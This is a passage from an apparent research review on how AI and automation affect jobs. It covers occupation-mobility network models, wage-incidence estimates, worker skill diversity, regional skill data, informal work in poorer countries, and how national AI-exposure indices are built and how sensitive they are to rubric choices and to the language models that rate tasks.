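*Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs* (Dworkin, 2019) linked American jobs by the skills, knowledge and abilities they require. The pattern of links increased the burden of automation on workers in some sectors and reduced it in others. Recommendations for new jobs were also better when they took shared skills into account than when they relied only on automation risk and job growth. A skills network can rate a job move that nobody has made yet, but it can't show whether an employer would hire the worker.

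The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) uses another network of this type, which links occupations that share work activities and gives rare activities more weight. Two jobs that both involve repairing aircraft engines are therefore closer than two that both involve answering email. The occupations most exposed to AI (management, office support, and business and finance) are at the centre of this network. According to the review, office workers may find it easy to move to other occupations because their jobs resemble so many others, or large cuts in office jobs may remove the routes that other workers use to change occupations. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the neighbouring jobs are exposed too.

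The US city network described earlier is based on co-location, which is useful for judging which jobs a place can support together but is a poor guide to which jobs a person can move into. A town with a large hospital will have many surgeons and many hospital cleaners, but few cleaners become surgeons. Li and Neffke's results for industries also suggest that co-location is a weak guide, since two industries with similar workforces were only slightly more likely to share a city.

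### How automation spreads through job moves

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues used their network to study automation's indirect effects. Software is unlikely to replace childcare workers directly, but if automation displaces people in other occupations who could do childcare, those people will compete with them for the same vacancies. Statistical technicians' work is much easier to automate, but they may have good alternative jobs to move into.

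The model keeps track of employed workers, unemployed workers and vacancies in each occupation, and it advances in short steps. At each step, employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies. Part of this is ordinary turnover, at a fixed rate. The rest depends on the gap between the number of jobs in an occupation, filled or vacant, and the number that employers want. The extra probability that a worker in occupation *i* loses their job is

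$$\alpha_i = \gamma\,\frac{\max(0,\; d_i - d_i^{\dagger})}{e_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the current number of jobs, $d_i^{\dagger}$ is the target, $e_i$ is the number of people employed and $\gamma$ is how fast employers adjust. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and 50 vacancies, and automation lowers the target to 950. The gap is 100. If employers close a fifth of it at each step, every worker has an extra 2% chance of dismissal. When the target is above the current number of jobs, a similar formula makes employers open more vacancies.

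Each unemployed person then applies for one job. The probability that someone from occupation *i* applies in occupation *j* is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}}$$

where $v_j$ is the number of vacancies in *j*. A clerk might have a link of 0.5 to clerical work, 0.3 to bookkeeping and 0.2 to sales. If there are 10 clerical vacancies, 20 in bookkeeping and 50 in sales, the clerk applies for them with probabilities of 24%, 29% and 48%. Sales has the weakest link but gets the most applications because it has the most openings.

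Each vacancy goes to one of its applicants, picked at random, and a vacancy without applicants stays open. For a large workforce, the chance that an application to occupation *j* succeeds is approximately

$$p_j = \frac{v_j}{s_j}\left(1 - e^{-s_j / v_j}\right)$$

where $s_j$ is the total number of applications for the $v_j$ vacancies. With one application per vacancy, the chance is 63%. It is below 100% because several people will apply for some jobs and nobody for others. With three applications per vacancy it falls to 32%. This is how a shock reaches occupations that automation doesn't touch. Displaced clerks raise the number of applications in sales, so a salesperson who loses a job for some unrelated reason takes longer to find another.

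To simulate automation, the team lowered the target in some occupations and raised it in others. They based the size of each change on Frey and Osborne's ratings of the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, treating that probability as the share of jobs lost. They acknowledge that the ratings describe only what is technically possible. They also assumed that working hours fall enough to keep the total number of jobs the same. The shock lasts 30 years, with most of the change happening in about ten.

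The team fitted the model's parameters to the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to fall when vacancies rise. They made total demand for labour rise and fall in a smooth wave, like a business cycle, and adjusted the wave and the turnover rates until the model's curve resembled the American one from December 2007 to December 2018. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the resulting rates. At each time step, 1.6% of workers leave their jobs through ordinary turnover, and employers open new vacancies equal to 1.2% of the workforce.

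The calibration matches two national totals over one business cycle, which is little evidence that the model is accurate for any particular occupation. The team recognised that they might have overfitted the curve. When they set the turnover rates by another method, the exact numbers changed but the overall pattern did not.

The main result is a comparison between the real network and an imaginary one in which anyone can take any job:

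| Simulated US labour market | Network of recorded job moves | Anyone can take any job |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before automation | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | about 2.6% | almost unchanged |

Even before automation, limits on which occupations workers can move between raise unemployment by 29%. Automation then adds 1.4 percentage points at the peak in the real network and 0.6 in the imaginary one. In the simulated workforce of 1.5 million, that is 21,000 more people out of work instead of 9,000. The total number of jobs never falls, but unemployment rises because vacancies open in occupations that displaced workers rarely enter.

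Two occupations with the same risk can fare very differently. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a risk rating of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, even though their ratings are below 0.2. Low-paid occupations are more likely to do worse in the real network than in the imaginary one, while nearly all high-paid occupations do better.

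The team suspected that the shock does so much damage because neighbouring occupations tend to have similar ratings, leaving some workers with no good alternatives nearby. Randomly shuffling the ratings among occupations gave results that support this. Adding links between shrinking and growing occupations that share work activities, as a retraining programme might do, softened the effects.

The results depend heavily on the ratings. When the team used a different set, which measures how suitable each occupation is for machine learning, total unemployment did not noticeably change. That set gives most occupations similar scores, so demand barely shifts between them and few people need to move. If a forecaster uses AI exposure scores in the model, the size of the effect will therefore depend on how unequal the scores are.

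The model also leaves out wages and distance. When an occupation loses half its jobs, its wages cannot fall and bring some of them back, and a worker in Ohio can take a job in Texas as easily as one nearby. The main simulation assumes that total demand for labour does not fall. If it does fall, more people lose their jobs in every occupation. The team suggests calibrating the model with changes in individual occupations during past recessions. This would also test the model better, since the present calibration uses no data on how occupations fared.

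### When neighbouring jobs are exposed too

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) also accounts for wages. In its model, workers' productivity varies by occupation, and each worker chooses the occupation that pays them most. Someone who is good at one job tends to be good at similar ones, so workers move more easily between similar jobs. Fan scored 306 US occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and had ChatGPT rate whether automation or AI could do each of 19,200 tasks.

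A fall in demand for an occupation lowers both its wages and its employment. If every pair of occupations is equally easy to move between, the share of the shock that falls on wages is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \theta}$$

where $\sigma$ is how strongly employers respond to wages and $\theta$ is how readily workers change occupation. Easy movement protects wages because the workers who stay become scarcer. Fan takes 1.34 for $\sigma$ from earlier research and estimates $\theta$ from the response of American jobs and wages to automation between 1980 and 2000. On the assumption that all moves are equally easy, $\theta$ is 3.12 and wages take 30% of any shock.

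Once the model allows for similarity between jobs, $\theta$ varies widely. It is only 1.10 between jobs that use different kinds of skill, but 2.1 between manual jobs, 4.4 between interpersonal jobs and 4.8 between cognitive jobs. With these values, the formula gives a rough range for the share of a shock that falls on wages. If a shock hits only one cognitive job, workers can move to other cognitive jobs, and wages absorb 1.34 ÷ (1.34 + 4.8), or about 22% of the shock. If it hits all cognitive jobs equally, workers can escape only by moving to another kind of work, and wages absorb 1.34 ÷ (1.34 + 1.10), or about 55%.

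Real occupations mix several skills, so Fan's estimates are less extreme. Wages absorb between 20% and 50% of the shock across occupations, averaging 35% for automation and 37% for AI. Employment therefore still absorbs most of it in the long run. In an occupation where wages absorb 45%, a 30% fall in demand cuts wages by 13.5%, compared with 9% in the simpler model.

Wages absorb more of the effect of automation when it spreads quickly. Automation after 1985 took decades to spread, and employment absorbed about two thirds of its effect. In a scenario where AI reaches the same scale by 2030, employment at first absorbs less than a third, and wages fall sharply. The faster scenario is probably more relevant to a country that relies on call centres, since firms can adopt software much faster than they can install robots.

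Fan measured how tightly the exposed jobs cluster by splitting the ratings into separate patterns across occupations. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is low when a shock that follows that pattern leaves workers few occupations to move to. The share of the shock that falls on wages is $\sigma / (\sigma + \lambda)$, which is 43% for the pattern that is hardest to escape, where $\lambda$ is about 1.8, and 25% for a pattern with a $\lambda$ of 4. The hardest pattern to escape accounts for 44% of the variation in exposure to AI, compared with 23% of the variation in exposure to earlier automation.

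Fan contrasts this with competition from Chinese imports, which was spread more evenly over the patterns. But the largest part of the import shock, which accounts for 34% of its variation, had a $\lambda$ of 2.1. This implies that 39% of that part fell on wages, so it was nearly as hard for workers to escape as the corresponding part of the AI shock.

Changing occupation makes up for little of workers' lost wages. Workers whose wages fall by 40 log points, or about a third, recover 20% of the loss by switching if the cause is automation and about 27% if it is AI. Cognitive skills carry over to other jobs better than manual skills do, so office workers recover somewhat more than welders, even though many of the jobs they could move to are also exposed. Relative to the size of the shock, people in jobs that AI can't do gain more than exposed workers lose, because few former office workers can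 enter those jobs and compete with them.

The study also found that average wages understated the loss in pay from automation. Fan followed people who stayed in the same jobs and found that by 2019 wages in the most automatable occupations had fallen 60 log points, or about 45%, behind those in the least automatable. The gap in average wages was only half as large in log points, because less productive workers had left, which raised the average. Many poorer countries have only average wages, so analysts there could underestimate the damage by a similar margin.

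Fan's AI figures are scenarios that assume a given AI exposure rating will cut wages by as much as the same automation rating did between 1980 and 2010. The estimates of how easily people switch between kinds of skill are also imprecise. For 1980 to 2010, $\theta$ is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.50, which is consistent with anything from almost no movement to about 2. If $\theta$ were 2, 40% of a shock to a whole group of similar jobs would fall on wages, instead of 55%.

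Fan's model has no unemployment and the model of del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues has fixed wages, so they predict different harms from automation. A real labour market would probably suffer some of both. Neither model includes people looking for their first job, although *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) suggests that young Americans in exposed occupations have lost ground through less hiring rather than more layoffs. If firms stop hiring and training new bookkeepers, for example, a country can lose know-how even if no current worker is displaced.

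Fan's clusters raise a difficulty for the diversification path from call centres to accounting. The jobs closest to call-centre work, such as data entry, payroll and bookkeeping, are the ones displaced staff are most likely to move into, and they are also the industries the country hoped to enter next. These moves would look easy in a skills network, and the industries would look close in a product network, but AI could remove both options at once.

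### Which workers adapt

Occupation networks treat everyone in a job alike, although two clerks with the same title may have very different prospects. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) looked at individual workers in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*. They start from the argument that a worker's resilience depends on skills as well as exposure, and credit it to a 2026 working paper by Manning and Aguirre on how adaptable American workers are to displacement by AI.

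One study used the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million US workers, who listed 16,753 different skills. Skills that often appear on the same profile are linked, and each link has a direction. If most people who list machine learning also list statistics, but few who list statistics also list machine learning, statistics counts as the more general skill. A worker is specialised if most of their skills are narrow ones that lead to few others.

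The skills fall into 12 broad domains, such as finance or software. Diversity is the effective number of domains a worker covers:

$$D_i = \exp\left(-\sum_c p_{ic} \ln p_{ic}\right)$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the share of worker *i*'s skills in domain *c*. Someone with half their skills in finance and half in software scores 2. Someone with 90% in finance and 10% in software scores about 1.4, because the second domain hardly counts. Carpanelli and colleagues then divided the workers into 100 equal groups by specialisation and compared each person's diversity with the highest in their group. If the highest score is 4, the two workers get 0.50 and 0.35. The researchers call this closeness to the "diversity frontier".

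The researchers measured workers' skills in 2020–2022 and their careers in 2023–2025. Specialised workers tended to be in better-paid occupations. Workers with diverse skills more often learned new ones, changed roles and moved into jobs with lower AI exposure. Closeness to the frontier was most strongly associated with learning and mobility, and the researchers conclude that the most adaptable workers combine expertise with breadth.

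The evidence for that last step is weaker. Within each group, everyone's diversity is divided by the same number, so the frontier score ranks people the same way diversity does and differs only in comparisons between groups. The main regressions include only one measure at a time, so it is hard to tell how much the frontier score adds to diversity alone. The top score in a group of about 24,000 people may also come from a single unusual profile.

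The findings may have other explanations. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and those who keep them up to date may also be the ones looking for new jobs. The researchers adjust for how often people edited their profiles, as well as for age, education and number of skills, but describe their results as associations. Their sample over-represents highly skilled, digitally active workers. Most importantly, they study everyone's career moves, including voluntary moves to better jobs, so the results may not apply to people who were laid off and are looking for work in a shrinking field.

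Call-centre agents who only handle scripted calls gain little breadth. If the association does hold for displaced workers, agents in outsourcing countries who also learn some sales, scheduling or claims work may be able to move into more jobs. How well an industry prepares workers for other jobs would then depend on how employers divide up the work, which export records and exposure scores don't measure.

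### Regions

Displaced workers usually look for work close to home, so the effect of a shock also depends on which other jobs exist there. In the earlier example, the application formula gave a clerk probabilities of 24%, 29% and 48% of applying for clerical, bookkeeping and sales jobs. If the region has no bookkeeping vacancies, the probabilities become 33% for clerical work and 67% for sales. More former clerks then compete with the region's salespeople, and none can move into bookkeeping, which would have used their skills best.

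The equations of del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues work for a labour force of about 1.4 million or more, so an analyst could apply them to a large region. But the model would be of limited use for studying how regions enter new kinds of work. In the model, employers open vacancies in proportion to the number of workers an occupation already has, so an occupation with no workers never hires anyone. A region without accountants would never gain any, however many suitable clerks it had. The model can therefore show existing jobs disappearing, but it cannot represent the loss of an industry that would otherwise have started.

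Relatedness density describes entry into new activities, and researchers now have detailed data to calculate it for regions. *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (Howell, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies the product-space method to the skills named in 433.6 million American job adverts from 2010 to 2024, with counties in place of countries and skill mentions in place of exports.

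The dataset gives each county's average density around the skills in which it does not yet specialise. A county that lacks three skills, with densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, scores 0.4. It also gives each county's coherence, which is the average proximity among the skills in which it already specialises:

$$C_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|(|S_c|-1)} \sum_{s \in S_c}\; \sum_{s' \in S_c,\, s' \neq s} \varphi_{ss'}$$

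$S_c$ is the set of skills county $c$ specialises in, and $\varphi_{ss'}$ is the proximity of skills $s$ and $s'$. Suppose a county specialises in typing, filing and customer service, and the three pairs of skills have proximities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The county's coherence is then 0.5.

Researchers usually regard coherence as a strength. Related industries lasted longer in Swedish regions, and countries were less likely to lose software specialities that were closely related to their other specialities. Fan's results give reason to doubt that coherence will remain a strength under AI. A county that specialises only in forms of office work is highly coherent, but one technology could weaken all its specialities, and its displaced workers would have few safe jobs nearby that use similar skills. Coherence in nursing and social care would probably still protect a county. A useful test would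 compare how many specialities were lost in equally coherent regions with different levels of exposure to AI.

Such a test would need to allow for the ordinary loss of specialities. Howell and colleagues count how many skills in each county rise above an RCA of 1 or fall back below it from one year to the next. As with exports, some of these crossings reflect tiny changes. They also measure how far the whole mix of skills shifted, using the cosine distance:

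$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_s a_s b_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s a_s^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s b_s^2}}$$

where $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the numbers of times the county's adverts mentioned skill *s* in the earlier and the later year. The distance is 0 if the proportions stay the same and 1 if the two years have no skills in common. If adverts mention typing and sales equally often in one year and only sales in the next, it is about 0.29. This measure avoids the threshold at 1, though it can't show whether a county moved towards more promising work.

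Another limit is that the adverts end in 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, so the longest comparison centred on the release would run from about 2021 to 2024. If regions lost specialities as fast as countries lost export specialities in the late 1990s, about 23% would disappear within three years even without AI, and some of those would soon return. A three-year study could still show that exposed specialities disappeared more often than others of similar strength. It could not show that the losses were permanent, and it would be hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the unusual hiring in the pandemic years.

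Finally, job adverts record the skills employers ask for, but workers can keep their skills after demand for them falls. A county may stop advertising for bookkeepers long before its bookkeepers lose their skills, so adverts may make a region's skill losses look larger and faster than they are. The skills that remain matter more for judging whether the region could still enter an industry.

### Countries with much informal work

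Almost all of this research covers rich countries, mostly the United States, because it depends on data that few other countries collect. The job-move network needs surveys that follow people as they change occupations. Fan's estimates use three decades of data on wages and employment by detailed occupation. Calibrating a model to the Beveridge curve also requires vacancy figures. LinkedIn profiles and online job adverts are more widely available, but in a poor country they would mostly cover graduates in large cities.

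*AI and jobs* notes that most exposure ratings also use American data on skills, and that the tasks within an occupation can differ a good deal between rich and poor countries. A bookkeeper in a small Kenyan firm may spend much of the day dealing with paper receipts and customers. Applying American ratings and networks to Kenya would therefore give wrong estimates of both how exposed the job is and which other jobs resemble it.

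Informal work, meaning jobs and small businesses without contracts, registration or social insurance, creates a deeper problem. In the model of del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, someone who loses a job stays unemployed until a vacancy comes up. Where there is no unemployment benefit, few people can afford to wait. A laid-off call-centre worker may be selling phone credit, driving a motorcycle taxi or helping on a relative's farm within days. Official unemployment would hardly rise, so measuring harm by unemployment would miss most of the damage.

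Informal work also has no vacancies in the model's sense. Anyone can start selling phone credit, and each new seller takes some customers from the others. The harm would then spread through lower earnings, as in Fan's model, and reach people who have never worked in an office. But Fan's estimates of how easily workers move come from a country where most people earn a wage, and moving into informal trade is likely to be far easier than moving back. Surveys often record informal earnings badly or not at all, so re-estimating the model would be difficult.

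The clustering of exposed jobs probably carries over to poorer countries better than the models' numerical estimates do. Payroll and data entry need similar skills in Manila and in Ohio, and software that can do one can often do the other. Kruse and colleagues found that poorer countries mostly diversify by moving the same type of work into a new industry, which also suggests that related jobs matter at least as much there as in richer countries. Neither model gives an estimate of the effect on unemployment or wages that a forecaster could apply to India or Kenya.

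National averages would understate the problem even with better data. In a country where few people work in offices, losing several thousand call-centre jobs barely changes total employment or average pay. Yet those workers may include many of the country's people with experience of foreign clients, quality targets and written English. If they move into informal trade, the country loses people who could have started or staffed its next service industry. To detect this, researchers would need surveys that follow the same workers after they leave the industry and cover both formal and informal jobs.

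## How task-exposure scores rank countries

Occupation networks depend on surveys that few poor countries run, but a national exposure score needs only a count of workers in each occupation and a set of ratings of how exposed each occupation is. The ratings can come from another country, so researchers have published scores for well over a hundred countries. Most of these scores put the same countries near the top and bottom, but their estimates of how exposed each country is differ.

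### From a rubric to a national score

To build a score, researchers start with a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether AI could do a given task. People or language models apply the rubric to a long list of tasks, and researchers average the results by occupation and then, as described earlier, by country.

Eloundou and colleagues established this method in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. Their tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each occupation. People and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, sorted the tasks into four classes. E1 contains tasks that a language model alone could cut to half the time or less. E2 contains tasks that would also need extra software built around the model, E3 those that would need the model to handle images, and E0 everything else. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in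 *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the scoring as:

$$\beta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for E1} \\ \delta & \text{for E2 and E3} \\ 0 & \text{for E0} \end{cases} \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, with two in E1, six in E2 and two in E0. Their score is (2 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Using scores like these, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for 80% of American workers, and at least half for 19%.

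Many countries classify jobs by an international system called ISCO-08, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an AI exposure index for it in 2025. According to Murugan and colleagues, the ILO's researchers took 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the results to predict scores for all the tasks.

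### Countries ranked by fixed scores

Murugan and colleagues used the ILO's scores to compare 141 countries. The employment figures divide each workforce into only 40 groups, so the researchers gave each group the unweighted average of its occupations' scores. Lawyers and musicians share a group, for example. If they were its only occupations and scored 0.6 and 0.2, the group would score 0.4 in every country, even one with nine lawyers for every musician, where the correct score would be 0.56.

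National exposure runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg and Singapore. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because they lack suitable employment data. Business and administration staff account for 39% of Luxembourg's exposure. In Burundi, subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69%, because so many people do this work and its score is above zero. This is also why Luxembourg's exposure is only 2.6 times Burundi's.

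The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. Each additional 10 percentage points of white-collar employment is associated with about 0.024 more exposure. White-collar workers make up 61% of employment in the United States and 5% in Mozambique, so this relationship alone implies a gap of about 0.14 between them. National income explains 77% of the variation, but adding it to white-collar share raises the total only from 91% to 93%. A government that knows its white-collar share therefore learns little more about its position from the index.

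The ranking of countries barely changes when Murugan and colleagues replace the ILO's scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.993. This agreement confirms little, because both indices rate office work above farm work and use the same employment figures, so they could hardly rank countries differently.

Agreement between indices is much weaker within office work. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three current models rated 17,951 combinations of task and occupation, using a rubric that first screens out physical work. Their scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues across all tasks, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that passed the screen. Some of the drop is inevitable because the remaining tasks are more alike. Still, forecasting whether AI will reach call centres before accounting requires comparing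 kinds of office work, and on those comparisons the indices are much less consistent than their national rankings suggest.

A small industry also has little effect on national exposure. Suppose 2% of a country's workers move from shop jobs with a score of 0.3 to call centres with a score of 0.6. National exposure rises by 0.006, too little to change the country's rank much, even if those call centres are the country's main route to developing an accounting industry.

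Differences between groups of workers can be larger. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, women score 0.30 and men 0.22. Men are more exposed in countries such as Pakistan, where more women work in farming or household businesses.

### Income from abroad

A country can also depend on jobs that its citizens hold abroad. Tajikistan has a low score of 0.222, at the 21st percentile. But remittances, the money that migrants send home, reached $6.8 billion in 2024, or 47.9% of economic output. In 2021, the latest year with figures for each sending country, 79% of remittances came from Russia, which scores 0.298. If AI reduces migrants' earnings in Russia, families in Tajikistan lose income even if nobody there uses AI.

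After accounting for remittances, Murugan and colleagues put Tajikistan's exposure at 0.300, about the 75th percentile. The adjustment raised estimated exposure in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of economic output. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador are also vulnerable, because remittances are about a quarter of their output and more than 80% of the money comes from the United States.

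Tajikistan's score of 0.300 seems too high. If remittances counted for 47.9% of its exposure and domestic work for the rest, the score would be about 0.52 × 0.222 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.26, near the middle of the ranking. Instead, it is roughly the average for the countries the remittances come from, which suggests that the method gives little or no weight to work inside Tajikistan. The method also treats migrants as average workers in their host country. If most Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, their earnings are less exposed than Russia's score implies.

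Murugan and colleagues mention outsourcing as another link between economies but calculate only the effect of remittances. A similar calculation for trade in services would be more useful for studying diversification paths. A call centre in Manila that serves American banks, for example, depends on how fast those banks adopt AI.

### Shares of jobs instead of averages

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, generative AI would be more likely to replace the worker than to assist them in about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could assist workers in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries.

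The threefold gap looks much larger than the gaps between averages, partly because it comes from counting only jobs above a cutoff. Suppose that in one country 60% of workers have a score of 0.15, 30% have 0.3 and 10% have 0.6. In another, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. The second country's average score is 0.375, just over one and a half times the first's 0.24. But if only jobs above 0.5 count as automatable, the shares are 30% and 10%, and the second country looks three times as exposed.

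The World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) describes these jobs as "at risk" of automation. The report it accompanies calls them "amenable" to automation, which is more accurate for a measure of feasibility.

Disruption from generative AI may reach developing countries before productivity gains do, because weak digital infrastructure limits the benefits, according to the background study described in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. The study covers 135 countries and about two-thirds of the world's employment.

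### The same task in 124 countries

A clerk who checks land titles may search an online register in one country and visit several local offices in another. To capture such differences, Garg and colleagues' October 2026 version of the *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to rate the same 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, producing 2.3 million ratings.

The rubric has four levels. Level 0 means current technology offers no economic way to reduce the labour a task needs, and level 1 means it can help the worker without saving much labour. At level 2, technology could take over a meaningful part of the task, and at level 3, most of it. The Atlas counts tasks at levels 2 and 3 as exposed.

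In low-income countries, 43.2% of task-country pairs were exposed under the American ratings but not under the local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations by exposure also differed more from the American one in poorer countries, with a correlation of 0.76 in a typical low-income country and 0.95 in a typical high-income country. Applying the American ratings to a poor country may therefore give both the wrong level of exposure and the wrong list of exposed jobs.

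The share of exposed tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The Atlas's range is much wider than the others, but they measure different things:

| Measure | What the number means | Technology | Range or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murugan and colleagues | Average score of a country's workers | Frontier AI | 0.14 (Burundi) to 0.37 (Luxembourg) |
| World Bank | Share of jobs that AI is more likely to automate than assist | Generative AI | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) against 14.2% (high-income) |
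| Garg and colleagues | Share of an American list of tasks | All automation | 3.3% (South Sudan) to 61.6% (China) |

The Atlas counts tasks exposed to robots and ordinary software as well as AI. AI plays a central part in about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries, compared with more than 70% in the richest. If a poor country has 10% of its tasks exposed and a rich one has 55%, the gap is 5.5-fold. Counting only tasks in which AI is central would reduce those shares to about 3.5% and 38.5%, widening the gap to elevenfold.

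The Atlas's headline shares are also not weighted by how many people do each task. South Sudan's share includes the tasks of an American actuary whether or not anyone there is an actuary, and having a million farmers adds no weight to farming tasks. China's 61.6% is therefore the share of tasks on the American list that can feasibly be automated under Chinese conditions, not the share of Chinese jobs or working time that is exposed.

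The ratings depend on the information a language model has about each country, which may be little more than the country's income. Garg and colleagues checked some of the ratings with a second model. Its ratings were within one level of the originals for 95.0% of tasks, but the two models agreed on whether a task was exposed for only 75.1%. The first figure makes the method look better than it is, because levels 1 and 2 are one level apart but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for exposure. Surveys of firms' technology partly support the local ratings but cannot confirm individual ones.

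Local ratings may also understate the exposure of exporters. A call centre in a country with few digital records may work entirely in an American client's software, and the client decides whether to automate the calls. For that industry, American conditions may predict automation better than local ones. A forecaster could use local ratings for firms that serve the home market and the client country's ratings for exported services.

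### Credit for software that nobody has built

The choice of δ, the partial credit for tasks that need extra software or vision, can affect a score more than any judgement about what AI can do. The bookkeeper in the earlier example scores 0.2 if δ is 0, 0.5 if δ is 0.5 and 0.8 if δ is 1.

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues tested this with an index that anyone can recalculate. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 task-occupation pairs using an updated rubric. In one version, the models also received recent news and research about AI, details of working conditions, and instructions to break each task into steps and judge it by the step that takes up most of the time. Another version used the same information but weighted the models to match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The table shows how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

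| Credit for tasks needing extra software or vision (δ) | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

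Under the 2023 ratings, the choice of δ alone changes the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold. The new ratings are less sensitive to δ because the models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the partial-credit classes, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4. As a result, the new ratings give more exposed workers than the old ones at low values of δ and fewer at high values. Mouchel and colleagues argue that evidence cannot determine the right value, because it depends on how much unrealised potential a user wants to count.

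The purpose of a forecast can still narrow the choice of δ. An employer planning next year's staffing might set it near 0 instead of at the standard value of one half. A country assessing whether call centres could lead to accounting over the next decade should set it above one half, because firms have years to build the missing software.

The information given to the models also affects which workers appear exposed. The average score of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers fell from 0.177 under the 2023 ratings to 0.127 with the extra information, while that of the highest-paid fifth barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.493. Mouchel and colleagues did not rank countries, but scores like these would probably widen the gap in measured exposure between rich and poor countries, since poor countries have more people in low-paid physical work.

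### Ratings made for 2023 models

The 2023 ratings understate what current AI can do. Eloundou and colleagues asked about a language model that could write and summarise, and considered additional software separately. The 2026 rubric of Mouchel and colleagues describes an agent that can plan, browse the web, and use office programs through the worker's own account. A 2023 chatbot could draft a reply to a customer who wanted a refund, but a clerk still had to find the order and enter the payment. An agent can now do those steps too if the clerk does them in a web browser, so the task may no longer need extra software.

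The same team's earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), also kept the original four classes and changed their definitions to fit current agents. Without this change, two indices can use the same labels for different capabilities.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites a study by Dominski and Lee, who had models rate each task at five stages of AI progress. The exposure of customer service rose from about 50% with early language models to over 80% with models that could reason about images and sound as well as text. A country where call centres are a main industry would underestimate the risk to them if it used the lower figure.

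It is harder to say how far off the old ratings are across all jobs, because the new average depends on whether the models receive extra information. The new ratings average 0.465 without it and 0.311 with it, compared with 0.348 in 2023. Some of this difference comes from judging whole tasks more strictly, so the average can fall even though AI has improved. Court reporters, for example, fall from 0.96 to 0.21 once the ratings are also matched to Claude use, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

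Counting only tasks that AI can speed up without further software (δ = 0), 13.9 million workers are in highly exposed occupations under the new ratings, compared with 5.5 million under the old ones. The new figure may still be too low. The models that produced the ratings are much smaller than the leading systems they rated, which Mouchel and colleagues think may have made the ratings cautious. The researchers also assume in their rubric that the agent has no special access to a company's internal systems, which many employers could provide.

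Lund and colleagues found that a general index of AI capability had risen by about 26% since the 2023 ratings. The index combines benchmark results and does not measure jobs, so the increase doesn't mean that 26% more tasks are exposed. It does show why an exposure score needs a date.

### Different raters, different scores

Updating the ratings with newer models is also difficult because different models give different ratings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the original rubric to the same tasks with three leading models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. If one model gave a country a score of 0.15, another might give it 0.54, a bigger difference than the entire range between Burundi and Luxembourg. In LISER's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job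 risk*, the share of occupations classed as highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51% across four models.

The three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave much closer occupational averages of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. The paper's separate check for physical work may have removed a common source of disagreement, but its newer models could also explain the closer averages. Lund and colleagues note that the models used by Yin, Vu and Persico disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical tasks.

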